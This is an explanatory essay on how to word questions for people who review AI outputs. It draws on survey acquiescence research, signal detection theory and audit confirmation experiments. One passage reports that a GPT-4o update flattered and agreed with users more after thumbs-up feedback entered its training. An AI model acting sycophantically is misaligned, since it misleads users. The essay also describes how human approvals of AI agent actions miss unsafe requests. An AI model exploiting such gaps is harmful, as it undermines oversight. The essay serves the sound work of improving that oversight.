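# Asking reviewers of AI outputs specific factual questions or asking for their endorsement

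## What is the difference between approving an output and answering a question about it?

Organisations that use AI systems often have a person review an output before anyone relies on it. The reviewer may be a clerk who compares figures with their source, or a programmer who decides whether a coding agent may run a command. The designer of the review can ask for endorsement, where the reviewer accepts or rejects the output as a whole, or ask specific factual questions, each about one property the reviewer can look up. The choice matters because a reviewer who clicks "correct" seems to have vouched for every fact in the output, but may have looked at none of them.

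Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The table for one company, Jelmoli, lists Scope 3 emissions (indirect emissions along the value chain, such as those from business travel) of 869 tonnes for 2019 and 533 tonnes for 2020. Suppose an AI system writes a one-page summary of that report that is correct except that it gives the 2020 figure as 869 tonnes, which it took from the wrong column. Beck and colleagues planted errors of this kind in their experiment because language models had made them on similar tables.

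Under an *endorsement prompt*, the reviewer sees the summary, the words "Is this summary correct?" and two buttons. An *item check* narrows the matter to one named property: "Does the table give 869 tonnes for Scope 3 emissions in 2020?" The reviewer still answers yes or no. A *fill-in question* leaves the figure out, as in "What does the table give for Scope 3 emissions in 2020?", and the reviewer has to supply a number. Someone who reads the table properly types 533, and a program compares that with the 869 in the summary. The reviewer need not notice any discrepancy. (A reviewer who slips into the 2019 column will type 869, and the error passes after all.)

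### What changes with the wording

An endorsement prompt and a fill-in question differ in three ways, so a study that compares only those two cannot show which difference caused its results.

| Prompt | How much the reviewer judges | Is the AI's answer on the screen? | Effort of "yes" against "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement prompt | The whole output | Yes | "Yes" is often cheaper |
| Item check | One property | Usually, inside the question itself | "Yes" is often cheaper |
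| Fill-in question | One property | Only if the designer leaves it there | No "yes" to click; copying is cheap if the AI's answer is visible |

The first difference is how much the reviewer has to judge at once. A reviewer asked to endorse a whole page must decide which facts to look up and how bad a mistake has to be before the page deserves a "no". An item check settles both points in advance. When the output is a single value, though, the two kinds of review are the same. Participants in the Beck experiment read a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", followed by "Is this correct?", which is both an endorsement prompt and an item check. The experiment therefore can't show the effect of splitting a long output into parts, though it provides a good deal of evidence about effort.

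Survey methodologists distinguish dependent verification, in which the checker sees the first answer, from independent verification, in which the checker does not. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) describes experiments in which people who checked other coders' work with the original codes in view missed at least half of the errors. Independent verification finds more errors, but it costs more, and the second person makes mistakes too. People produced the first answers in these experiments, so the figure doesn't estimate how many errors reviewers would miss in AI outputs.

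Teams that label text with the help of language models also have to choose whether annotators see the model's labels before making their own judgement. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that classifies speakers' attributes in several languages, hides the labels until the annotators have decided. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) tried both approaches. Its two annotators first corrected a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 text fragments, then worked without seeing any. Agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so they went back to correcting the model's labels for the next 160 fragments. That decision was reasonable for saving time, but the result is weak evidence about errors, since there were two annotators and agreement is not accuracy. Beck and colleagues point out that annotators who have all seen the same suggestions may agree because of the suggestions.

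The most easily overlooked difference is effort, which often comes after the reviewer clicks. Beck and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to type the right figure whenever they marked one "incorrect", while others could simply move on. Those who had to type corrections accepted more wrong figures and challenged fewer right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, 68% against 66%, but the gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. The extra work seems to have made participants more likely to answer "correct" without making them better at judging the tables.

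A surplus of "yes" answers can come from acquiescence, the tendency to agree whatever the question says, but it can also come from avoiding effort, which can produce a surplus of "no" answers just as well. *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys* (Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues, 2014) examined questions where "yes" brings a string of follow-up questions, comparing telephone answers with administrative records. It found strong support for the idea that respondents say "no" to shorten the interview, and less support for acquiescence. On a typical approval screen, "yes" is instead the answer that takes less effort.

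So an item check changes less than it appears to. The Jelmoli check still shows the reviewer 869, and the reviewer can still complete it with one click on "yes." A designer who wants a bigger change has to build it in, for instance by hiding the summary until the reviewer has answered, or by asking for the table's row and column whether the answer is yes or no. A fill-in question needs the same care, because if the summary is still visible, the quickest way to answer is to copy 869 from it.

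### Where reviewers meet these prompts

When AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer, request approval for an action, they ask only for endorsement. A typical request, shown in the AI company Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, contains a command, a short description of it, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" Three of the four options begin with "Yes". One approves the command, one also stops future requests for commands like it, and one hands later reviews to an automatic classifier. The fourth is "No", and a user who chooses it from the main conversation must add a comment or the agent's turn stops. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of such requests, though most of the commands are probably harmless.

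Chatbot users endorse or reject a whole answer when they click thumbs up or thumbs down, and they give an overall preference when they pick the better of two answers. A thumbs down usually means that something went wrong, but it doesn't identify what. Developers can use these verdicts in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company added thumbs data to the reward signals for an update of GPT-4o, which then flattered and agreed with users noticeably more. OpenAI suspects that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept this tendency in check.

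AWS's *Label verification and adjustment*, the manual for a data labelling service that closed to new customers in July 2026, makes a similar distinction between two kinds of job. In one, workers say whether existing labels are correct, or rate them. In the other, workers correct the labels, which resembles answering a fill-in question except that they start from the old label.

Rubrics, written lists of criteria, come closest to a set of item checks. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as replacing whole-output judgements with a yes/no verdict on each criterion, and contrasts them with choosing between two outputs and with scoring one output on a scale. The judges in that work are language models, but a human rater can use the same sort of list.

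### Two kinds of mistake

A reviewer can go wrong in two directions. A *false approval* is the acceptance of an output that is wrong, and a *false alarm* is the rejection or flagging of an output that is right. Each needs its own denominator. The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. (Beck and colleagues call the two undercorrection and overcorrection.)

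An approval prompt should be judged by both false approvals and false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything makes no false approvals but also refuses every legitimate request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a study of people who approve the actions of AI agents, reports both. With a conventional approval prompt, participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests, a false approval rate of 55%, and 110 of 120 legitimate ones, a false alarm rate of about 8%.

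Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick signals out of noise, puts this more exactly. It separates a reviewer's *sensitivity*, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, from the reviewer's *threshold*, the amount of evidence it takes before the reviewer objects. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose the theory as a framework for people who oversee AI. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects and F the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects, and let z turn a proportion into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. Then

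sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For the conventional prompt in the Hossain study, the hit rate H is 0.45 and the false-alarm rate F is about 0.083, which gives a sensitivity of roughly 1.26 when all participants are pooled. A sterner prompt might make the same people more suspicious but no more perceptive. If it cut false approvals from 55% to 25% while sensitivity stayed at 1.26, false alarms would rise from 8% to about 28%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes the same point about tests of people who check AI-assisted work: "A test that scores only hits rewards suspicion". It recommends placing true but surprising statements among the errors and counting how many of them the candidate changes.

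Overall accuracy can hide a trade of this sort. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, some saw a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with the system's help but saw no recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say a theme was present, while those who explored without one had about the same threshold as those who worked alone. Finding a theme is not quite the same as accepting the AI's proposal, so the study does not measure false approvals. It does show that displaying a recommendation can change which mistakes people make without significantly changing their overall accuracy.

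### A simple model of checking

Some arithmetic helps to keep apart the ways in which a prompt might work. Suppose a reviewer checks an output against its source with probability *c*, and a check of a wrong output finds the error with probability *d*. A reviewer who does not check approves with probability *y*. A wrong output can then get through in two ways, because a check missed the error or because nobody checked:

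P(approve | wrong) = *c*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *c*)*y*

Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and *c* = 0.5, *d* = 0.8 and *y* = 1. Reviewers check 25 of the wrong outputs and miss the error in 5. They approve the other 25 without checking, so 30 wrong outputs pass. If reviewers are instead asked a question they can't answer without checking the output, *c* rises to 1 and only 10 wrong outputs pass. These figures are invented for illustration.

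A prompt that makes reviewers more suspicious can also result in 10 false approvals. If *c* stays at 0.5 and *y* falls to 0.2, reviewers who have not checked mostly say "no". Five wrong outputs then pass after a check and five without one, so the two prompts are equally good if only false approvals are counted. But of the 950 right outputs, reviewers leave 475 unchecked and now reject 380 of those.

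Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat reliance on an AI answer as a choice in which people weigh, often without noticing, the effort of engaging with the task against what they gain by it. On this view, *c* depends on that trade-off, and a fill-in question raises *c* only to the extent that it stops reviewers from skipping the effort. A reviewer who can copy the AI's figure can answer without checking anything.

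A question can make everyone look at the output without raising *d*, unless it also directs attention to the right place. Participants in the Beck experiment caught 82% of planted misspellings and similar slips, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong emissions category, but only 31% of errors that depended on the definitions in the instructions. Because the same people caught most of the slips, few of them can have skipped the table altogether, so the low figure probably reflects a lack of understanding. With *d* = 0.31 and *c* = 1, the formula predicts that about 35 of the 50 wrong outputs pass, which is more than passed when reviewers checked half-heartedly but the errors were easy.

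The model leaves out false alarms, which occur because checks sometimes reject correct outputs. If that happens in 4% of checks, doubling *c* from 0.5 to 1 doubles the false alarms from 19 to 38. The model also ignores that reviewers skip questions or type anything the form will accept. Finally, *d* covers only errors that a check could catch, so for specific questions the formula holds only for the facts somebody thought to ask about. For example, a reviewer's correct answer that the table gives 533 tonnes doesn't show whether the rest of the page is right.

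## Do people agree too readily when asked to agree?

A reviewer who has not checked an output still has to give an answer, and the model of checking above does not specify how often that answer will be "yes". Survey researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) cites more than a hundred studies in which some people tended to agree with almost any statement, regardless of its content. If reviewers acquiesce in the same way, they will approve too many outputs on any prompt where "yes" means approval.

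Researchers have proposed several causes, each with some evidence behind it. Some people are agreeable by temperament and say yes to avoid friction. Respondents who feel lower in status than the interviewer may assume that the interviewer believes the statement, and defer to them. People also tend to test a claim by looking first for evidence that it is true, so someone who answers with little care may stop at the first reason to agree they remember. For example, almost anybody asked whether they are "generally happy" can remember a happy week. Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a reconsideration of the use of agree-disagree questions*, add that ordinary conversation may incline people to agree unless they have a reason not to, and that questionnaires usually list "agree" first.

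### Asking about the thing itself

One remedy is to stop asking for agreement. The European Social Survey, which interviews people across Europe, has asked respondents how far they agree that doctors usually discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it, with answers from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". In the rewritten version, the interviewer asks how often doctors do this, with answers from "never or almost never" to "always or almost always", none of which amounts to saying yes. Survey methodologists call the second version *item-specific*, or construct-specific, because its options describe the thing being measured.

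The rewrite also makes the question easier. To answer the agree/disagree version, respondents have to form their own estimate, say "about half the time", compare it with "usually", decide whether the difference counts as disagreement, and then decide how strongly they agree or disagree. Their answer is still ambiguous, because a person who disagrees may think that doctors rarely consult patients, or that they always do and "usually" is too weak. Endorsement prompts are ambiguous in the same way, since a reviewer who says "no" to "Is this summary correct?" may have found a wrong figure or may only dislike what the summary leaves out.

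Saris and colleagues compared the two formats in four experiments within the survey. Respondents answered three related questions in one format and, about an hour later, answered them again in another format that depended on the random group they were in. The design is called *split-ballot multitrait-multimethod*: it covers several opinions (traits) and several formats (methods), and the random groups (split ballots) spare each respondent from answering everything three times. The researchers can then separate two kinds of error. If a person's answers to different questions resemble one another more within a format than across formats, the format is producing some of the resemblance. Whatever variation neither the opinions nor the format can explain counts as random error. In symbols, with all variables except the random error standardised,

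answer = *h* × (systematic part) + random error

systematic part = *v* × (opinion) + *m* × (effect of the format)

Saris and colleagues define a question's quality as its reliability (*h*²) multiplied by its validity (*v*²). Quality is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences of opinion. The item-specific version of the question about discussing treatment had a reliability of 0.74 and a validity of 1, so its quality was 0.74. The agree/disagree version with "usually" had a reliability of 0.59 and a validity of 0.62, so its quality was 0.37.

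| Topic | Countries | Quality, item-specific | Quality, agree/disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| How doctors treat patients (two of three questions) | 14 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.37–0.40 with "usually", 0.18–0.20 with "rarely" |
| The respondent's own job | 10 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.58–0.64 (rating how true a statement is) |
| Which immigrants to admit | 23 | 0.85–0.89, or 0.76–0.77 when repeated later | 0.44–0.51 |
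| Effects of immigration | 23 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.21–0.47 |

The gap between these averages is large and appears in most countries, with a few exceptions such as Belgium, where the agree/disagree style did much better on the job questions. Part of the gap may come from wording, because the agree/disagree statements about the effects of immigration were all negative, while the item-specific questions offered answer scales with both a good and a bad end.

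The gap in quality doesn't show how many extra "agree" answers people gave. Quality depends on differences between people, so if everybody moved one step towards "agree", the averages would be wrong but quality would hardly change. Saris and colleagues also can't distinguish acquiescence from another habit, in which each person uses the agreement scale in their own consistent way. In the experiment about jobs, the poorer format lost quality through random error, which acquiescence would not explain.

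The third question about doctors, which I left out of the table's first row, asked whether they keep the whole truth from patients. 

The question about what doctors hold back had a quality of only 0.21 in the item-specific format, against 0.48 for the agree/disagree version with "usually". Saris and colleagues suspect that respondents did not know the answer. A better format cannot help people who lack the knowledge to answer, and the same probably applies to a reviewer who does not understand the definitions behind a figure.

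Other comparisons found much less difference between the formats. Lelkes and Weiss (2015), in *Much ado about acquiescence*, used two waves of the 2012 American National Election Study, a survey of US voters that asked about political efficacy (people's sense that they can influence politics) in both formats. The rewritten questions were no more reliable and no better at predicting what they should predict, even among the respondents most likely to acquiesce, for whom rewriting should have helped most. Lelkes and Weiss conclude that either agree/disagree questions do little harm or rewriting them doesn't fix the problem.

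Wessman (2023), in *Investigating acquiescence response bias in a few Swedish questions*, tested for acquiescence more directly by randomly assigning 4,444 members of a Swedish online panel to rate political proposals in one of three formats. In two of the formats, people also rated the opposites of two proposals, such as shrinking the public sector as well as enlarging it. Only 14 of the roughly 2,900 people who saw these pairs gave the most favourable answer to both sides. Opinions measured with the item-specific questions were slightly more closely linked to things they should be related to, such as views on the public sector to political ideology.

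The Swedish result is weaker evidence against acquiescence than it looks. Wessman counted only people who chose the top answer twice, so she missed anyone who mildly agreed with both sides. Her agreement scale also had four grades of agreement and only one option for not agreeing, which makes it a poor proxy for a choice between "yes" and "no". The layouts differed too, with the item-specific questions shown one to a screen and the others in a grid.

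Dykema and colleagues looked for every experiment that compared the formats directly, and found 20. Not all of them measured the same things.

| What the experiments measured | Item-specific better | No consistent difference | Agree/disagree better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Reliability | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Resistance to acquiescence | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Dykema and colleagues recommend item-specific questions for most purposes. That seems a fair reading, though a count like this gives a small experiment the same weight as one in 23 countries. They also warn that the paired questions usually differed in several ways, such as the order of the options, so it is hard to tell which change helped.

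One of the two studies in which agree/disagree questions were more reliable was their own, *Measuring Trust in Medical Researchers* (Dykema, Garbarski and colleagues, 2019). They interviewed 64 people about trust, half in each format, and found neither format more valid. People took longer to answer the item-specific questions and more often gave answers that fitted none of the options, apparently because the interviewer read the options aloud and people had to remember a list that kept changing. A reviewer who sees the options on a screen would not have to remember them.

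The extra effort may be part of the benefit. When a questionnaire repeats the same agreement scale, respondents can learn the pattern and stop thinking about each answer. Eye-tracking studies in the 2021 review found that people looked longer at item-specific options, which changed from one question to the next. But when both formats used a fixed set of options in a grid, response times did not differ. This suggests that some of the advantage comes from variety, which is missing when a reviewer sees "Is this correct?" two hundred times a day.

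### True or false?

Survey questions about facts are a better guide to review than questions about opinions, such as whether a respondent trusts doctors, because the answers can be checked. Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, asked people in the United States and China 53 questions over six surveys, mostly about political facts and rumours. Each question had two opposite versions, and each person saw one at random. For example, some people judged the statement that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and others the statement that he had not. Without acquiescence, the share who accept a claim should equal the share who reject its opposite.

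For 52 of the 53 questions, measured belief in the original claim was higher when people had to agree with it than when they had to reject its opposite. The gap was sometimes large. For example, 64% endorsed the statement that the FBI director had told Congress about newly found emails in October 2016, but only 22% rejected the statement that he had kept them to himself. He had told Congress, so here acquiescence made people look better informed than they were. The exception was a question about the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Hill and Roberts suspect that they worded the opposite statement badly.

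To estimate what people really believe, they assume that acquiescence pushes answers equally far in both directions:

answer to the original = belief + bias

answer to the opposite, reversed = belief − bias

The average of the two is the belief, and half the gap between them is the bias. For the FBI question, that gives a belief of 43% and a bias of 21 points. Hill and Roberts put the average bias at about 7 points in the American surveys and between 11 and 12 in the Chinese ones. To explain the higher Chinese figure, they suggest that respondents in China may not have known the rumours they were asked about, many of which related to the United States. However, most of the Chinese questions were about China's own affairs. The bias was no smaller for the 35 questions whose opposites differed by little more than the word "not", so clumsy rewording does not explain it.

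Paying people for accuracy did not remove the gap either. In several surveys, people could earn more by accurately reporting the probability that an economic or political statement was true. They still rated both statements and their opposites as too likely, with gaps of up to 46 points between the two wordings. However, people in the 2016 American survey had only 20 seconds for each judgement. The limit was meant to stop them from searching for the answer, which a good reviewer would do.

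Some of this may come from people who barely read the question. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) reanalysed the data and reproduced the main result, but they found a coding error. Fourteen of the 2,055 respondents in the 2020 American survey had an education level of −3105, a code for "none of the above" that the original analysis had treated as a number. Without them, the most educated respondents appeared to acquiesce most, which contradicted decades of research.

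In August 2025 Cruz and colleagues ran two preregistered replications, one on the original survey platform, Lucid, and one on a panel with better-quality respondents, Bovitz–Forthright. The average gap between wordings, 14.7 points in the original data, was 11.7 points in the new Lucid sample and 4.9 in the Bovitz one. Hill and Roberts define the bias as half this gap, so it would be about 2.5 points in the Bovitz panel. The odd link with education reappeared on Lucid but not on Bovitz, where the researchers could check people's stated education against the company's records. On Lucid, self-described postgraduates' answers differed by nearly 25 points between two wordings of a claim about pets being eaten in Springfield, Ohio.

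Cruz and colleagues conclude that inattentive and dishonest respondents produced the education result, and their comparison suggests that such people also account for much of the average gap. Attention checks only partly solved the problem, since a weaker link with education persisted among Lucid respondents who passed them all. But a gap of 4.9 points remained even on a good panel, so some people there lean towards "true" when they are unsure.

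This matters for experiments on review because many of them recruit online workers, as Beck and colleagues did. If these workers approve too much, it may be partly because they read so little. That isn't a reason to dismiss the results, since a paid reviewer late in a long shift may not read much more.

### What carries over to reviewers

None of these studies measured acquiescence in people checking AI outputs. Survey respondents report an opinion or search their memory, whereas a reviewer usually has the source at hand and can look up the answer instead of guessing. In the model of checking, acquiescence mainly raises *y*, the chance that a reviewer who has not checked will approve. Raising *y* from 0.5 to 1 adds 5 percentage points to the false approval rate if reviewers check 90% of outputs, and 25 points if they check half. So acquiescence should add the most false approvals where reviewers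 check less because checking is slow or they are in a hurry.

The proposed causes of acquiescence do not apply equally well to reviewers of AI outputs. Reviewers probably feel little need to be polite to a web form. Deference is more plausible, since a reviewer may trust the colleague who set up the task or the AI system itself. In the second case, acquiescence overlaps with automation bias. Saving effort fits best as an explanation, and it suggests that even a reviewer who checks can go wrong. Asked whether the Jelmoli table gives 869 tonnes for 2020, a hurried reviewer may scan the table for 869, find it in the 2019 column and click "yes". That would lower *d*, the chance that a check finds the error, rather than raise *y*. This is an inference from the theory, and studies of survey respondents who confirm false prefilled answers provide more direct evidence.

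An item check invites a "yes" just as an endorsement prompt does, and a column of ten checks resembles the repetitive grids that survey respondents learn to answer without much thought. An item check may still help by directing the reviewer's attention to the right place, but that benefit is unrelated to acquiescence.

### Making "yes" the sign of an error

A designer can word some checks so that "yes" means there is a problem, as in "Does the table give a figure other than 869 tonnes for 2020?" A reviewer who says yes to everything will then flag some outputs instead of passing them all. Survey designers have long mixed positive and negative statements in questionnaires for a similar purpose, with discouraging results. In the doctor experiment, agree/disagree statements with "rarely" had about half the quality of those with "usually". Respondents also have to work through a double negative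 to reject a statement such as "My gender does not affect the way others treat me". True opposites are hard to write too, since "boring" and "not interesting" do not mean quite the same thing.

*To Mix or Not to Mix Positively and Negatively Worded Items* (2024), from IEA, which runs a large international test of mathematics and science, cites studies that flagged between 1% and 36% of respondents for answering opposite statements too similarly. Such answers may come from a tendency to agree, but some respondents disagreed with both statements, and others may have missed a "not".

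Mixing ordinary and reversed questions doesn't make careless reviewers careful, either. Take the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, where reviewers check half, find 80% of the errors in that half and otherwise say "yes". With ordinary wording, 30 wrong outputs pass. If half the questions are reversed and nobody misreads them, about 18 pass, but reviewers also flag about 238 correct outputs that they never looked at. Saris and colleagues similarly complain that balanced wording in surveys moves acquiescent people to the middle of the scale, although nothing suggests that they belong there. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026), which reports 160 tests of political attitude scales, found that acquiescence could reverse the apparent relationship between two attitudes, and that the results still depended on whether researchers balanced the wording.

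Reversed wording is more useful for measuring acquiescence than for preventing it. Suppose an organisation assigns the two wordings at random, and reviewers approve 95% of outputs under the ordinary wording and 85% under the reversed one. The method of Hill and Roberts would estimate the bias at 5 points and the approval rate without it at 90%. The organisation would learn how much its reviewers acquiesce as a group, but not which of the approved outputs are wrong. The method assumes that the bias is equally strong under both wordings, which could easily be false if a negative in the question confuses reviewers.

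Reviewers could also choose between two statements instead of answering "yes" or "no". The American National Election Study does this with disputed facts, asking which of two opposite statements is more likely to be true, and Cruz and colleagues prefer this format to agree/disagree in most cases. For the Jelmoli summary, reviewers could choose between 869 and 533 tonnes, both of which appear in the table. The format needs a plausible alternative, though, and the order of the options can still affect the answers. When the election study asked a follow-up question about confidence, 15% of those who thought that vaccines cause autism said they were "extremely" confident if "extremely" was listed first, compared with 10% if it was listed last. A designer who offers two figures should therefore vary which one comes first.

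## Do people catch more errors when they supply a fact than when they confirm one?

For decades, auditors have had to choose between asking people to confirm a figure and asking them to supply it. To check whether customers owe a company what its books show, an auditor writes to a sample of them. A *positive confirmation* states the balance and asks the customer whether it is right, much as an item check does. A *blank confirmation* asks the customer to fill in the balance. A *negative confirmation* states the balance and asks for a reply only if it is wrong, so silence counts as agreement.

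These letters are closer to AI review than opinion surveys are, because customers can look up the correct balance and researchers can plant errors to see who notices. But customers don't work for the auditor and can ignore the letter. They also have their own money at stake, which should make them more careful than most reviewers.

### A clothing store's customers

Yeary (1975), in *An Empirical Study of Nonsampling Errors in the Confirmation of Accounts Receivable*, ran an experiment on customers of a men's clothing store in Stillwater, Oklahoma, where the average charge account balance was $73. He sent what looked like routine audit letters to the holders of 420 randomly chosen accounts, with replies going to a local accounting firm. Some letters gave the correct balance, and others gave one that was 5% or 20% too high or too low. Customers who didn't answer a positive or blank form got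 a second request about two weeks later. Yeary removed a few accounts, mostly because of bad addresses, which left 412.

| Form | Letters | Right answer | Wrong answer | No usable reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, right balance | 70 | 57 agreed | 0 | 13 |
| Positive, wrong balance | 136 | 63 objected | 42 confirmed it | 31 |
| Blank (the books were right) | 70 | 38 gave the right balance | 8 gave a wrong one | 24, one of them returned empty |
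| Negative, wrong balance | 136 | 26 objected | 1 agreed | 109 |

Of the 105 customers who replied to a positive form that stated a wrong balance, 40% confirmed the balance. An auditor can't tell from a confirmation alone whether the customer looked anything up. Planted errors show whether the customer did, since hardly anyone could correct a wrong balance without consulting a record.

The 42 false confirmations and the 8 wrong balances on blank forms are both customers' mistakes, but with different consequences. When a customer confirms a wrong balance, the auditor accepts the account as correct. A wrong balance written on a blank form doesn't match the books, so the auditor investigates. In a review of AI outputs, the first mistake would be a false approval and the second a false alarm.

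Yeary sent blank forms only for accounts that were correct, so he did not observe how many errors they would expose. But a blank form doesn't show the balance, so customers would presumably have answered the same way if the books had been wrong. Of the 70 customers, 46 filled in a figure, and almost any figure would have differed from a wrong one in the books. Blank forms might therefore have exposed about 66% of errors, compared with 46% for positive forms. The remaining third would not have been exposed, but the auditor could see that those replies were missing.

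This estimate depends on the monthly statements the store sent its customers being correct. In the experiment, only the letters were wrong. If a store's books were faulty, the statements might be wrong too, and a customer who filled in the blank form from a statement would copy the error, so the form would not catch it.

Yeary found that when the balance was right, the positive form got more right answers, fewer wrong ones and fewer missing replies than the other form. That comparison overstates how well the positive form works, because a customer who signs without looking is always right when the balance is right. If 31% of customers would confirm a wrong balance, as they did in the other groups, then about 22 of the 57 correct agreements gave the auditor no evidence that the balance was right. Taking this into account, Yeary preferred positive forms where a company's own controls were sound,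 and blank forms where the auditor had reason to suspect errors. He thought negative forms were of little use anywhere, since about 80% of the errors went unreported.

Customers were less likely to object to small errors. When the balance was wrong by 5% (usually about $4), 26 of 67 customers objected and 27 confirmed it. When it was wrong by 20%, 37 of 69 objected and 15 confirmed it. Some who didn't object to a small error may have noticed it but decided it wasn't worth a letter.

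Yeary also recorded which replies came only after a reminder, though he did not analyse them. Of the customers whose letter stated a wrong balance, 20 of the 70 who answered the first request confirmed the error, compared with 22 of the 35 who answered after the reminder. On the blank forms, the share of wrong balances hardly changed, from 5 of 32 to 3 of 14. The reminder may not have caused the difference, since people who need one may simply be less careful. Still, the pattern suggests that when reluctant people are pressed to confirm something, many sign without checking it.

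### Other audits with planted errors

Yeary's customers showed a typical level of care. The table compares four groups who received positive forms containing an error.

| Experiment | Planted error | Objected | Confirmed the error | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis, Neter and Palmer, bank customers | Altered code number | 59% | About 33% | 9% |
| Sauls, bank loans | Balance about 10% too high | 43% | 0% | 57% |
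| Sauls, savings accounts | Balance about 10% too high or low | 76% | 15% | 8% |
| Yeary, store accounts | Balance 5% or 20% too high or low | 46% | 31% | 23% |

Davis, Neter and Palmer published the first of these experiments in 1967. A bank printed a code number below the balance on customers' statements and later asked them to check both. The researchers altered the code on 200 of the requests. Customers returned 183 of these (91%), but about 36% of those who replied had missed the change. A high reply rate is therefore poor evidence of how many people checked. The code was probably easier to skip because it didn't affect anyone's money.

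*On the Problems of Nonresponse and Improper Response to Confirmation Requests* (Sauls, 1969) provides the main evidence that people can be trusted to check a stated figure. None of the 13 bank borrowers who replied to an overstated loan balance confirmed it. Five did not know the right amount but felt the figure was too high. But 13 replies are very few, and the bank sent this group no reminders because some borrowers had reacted angrily. At the credit union, where the errors were larger in dollars, nine of 59 savers still confirmed a wrong balance, accepting errors that averaged $423.

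Sauls also found that blank forms drew fewer replies. Of 100 borrowers who received a blank form, 54 did not answer, compared with 28 of 100 who received an ordinary one. The blank form asked for five things, including the date and amount of the last payment, and about 60% of the replies were incomplete. The gap in reply rates was smaller in absolute terms at the credit union, where 7 of 50 savers ignored the blank form and 2 of 50 ignored the ordinary one. No one in either group filled in a wrong balance, unlike in Yeary's store.

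Warren (1973), in *Selection Among Alternative Confirmation Forms*, returned to the same credit union to try to work out which form is best. When a positive form stated the wrong balance, only 29% of the members who replied said it was wrong, while 95% of those who replied about a right balance agreed with it. Warren assumed that every reply to a blank form would expose a wrong balance, because a member filling in the figure was unlikely to arrive at the same wrong one by chance. But when the books were right, only 47% of the 30 blank replies he analysed matched them, and the rest would have led an auditor to look for errors that didn't exist.

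These figures show why he could not rank the two forms. Suppose that 5% of accounts are wrong before anyone writes to the customers. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an account is wrong after each kind of reply:

| Customer's reply | Positive form | Blank form |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the books | 3.8% | 0%, by assumption |
| Disagrees with the books | 23% | 9% |

When a customer agrees with the balance stated on a positive form, the chance of an error falls only from 5% to 3.8%, whereas a matching figure filled in on a blank form rules out an error. Disagreement is stronger evidence of an error on a positive form, because people who object to a stated balance usually have a reason, while people who fill in a balance often get it wrong. Warren ranked one form above another only if it was at least as informative for every auditor, however that auditor weighed the two kinds of mistake.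 Negative forms came last by that standard, but neither blank nor positive forms ranked above the other. Blank forms also had a lower reply rate, 53% against 74% for positive forms.

Current American rules leave the choice open too. *AS 2310* (2023), the confirmation standard issued by the PCAOB, which oversees audits of public companies, applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. Paragraph .08 notes that a blank form may provide more reliable evidence than one that states the balance, but might bring fewer replies because it takes more effort. An auditor who gets no reply to a positive or blank form must follow up and, if that fails, test the account another way, such as by checking later payments or shipping documents. Under the standard, negative forms alone are not sufficient evidence.

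### Survey answers filled in beforehand

Interviewers in long-running surveys face a similar choice. When they return to a household each year, they can ask about its situation afresh or first remind people of their last answer. Reminders save time and stop people from reporting changes that never happened. But a reminder can be wrong, and a processing mistake in a German survey let researchers see how people respond when it is.

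*Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding* (Eggs and Jäckle, 2015) studied households that had reported in a survey that their unemployment benefit had ended. The next year, the interviewer wrongly told them they had reported still receiving it at the last interview, and asked until when the payments had continued. Official records confirmed that 280 of these households had not been receiving the benefit at the time of the earlier interview. In 180 of them (64%), the respondent accepted the false statement.

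The interviewer asked a fill-in question, since people had to supply a date, but the question assumed a false statement that people had to interrupt to correct. A fill-in question therefore guards against errors only in the fact that the person has to supply. If a reviewer is asked which page of a report gives Scope 3 emissions of 869 tonnes, the question has already given the reviewer the wrong figure.

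Eggs and Jäckle found that indirect measures of laziness did not predict who would accept the false statement. Survey researchers call this kind of laziness *satisficing*, which means settling for an answer that is good enough to get past the question. The measures included how often people rounded amounts of money, gave the same answer all the way down a list, or said "don't know". Interviewers' judgements of whether people seemed interested did not predict acceptance either, and neither did education or age.

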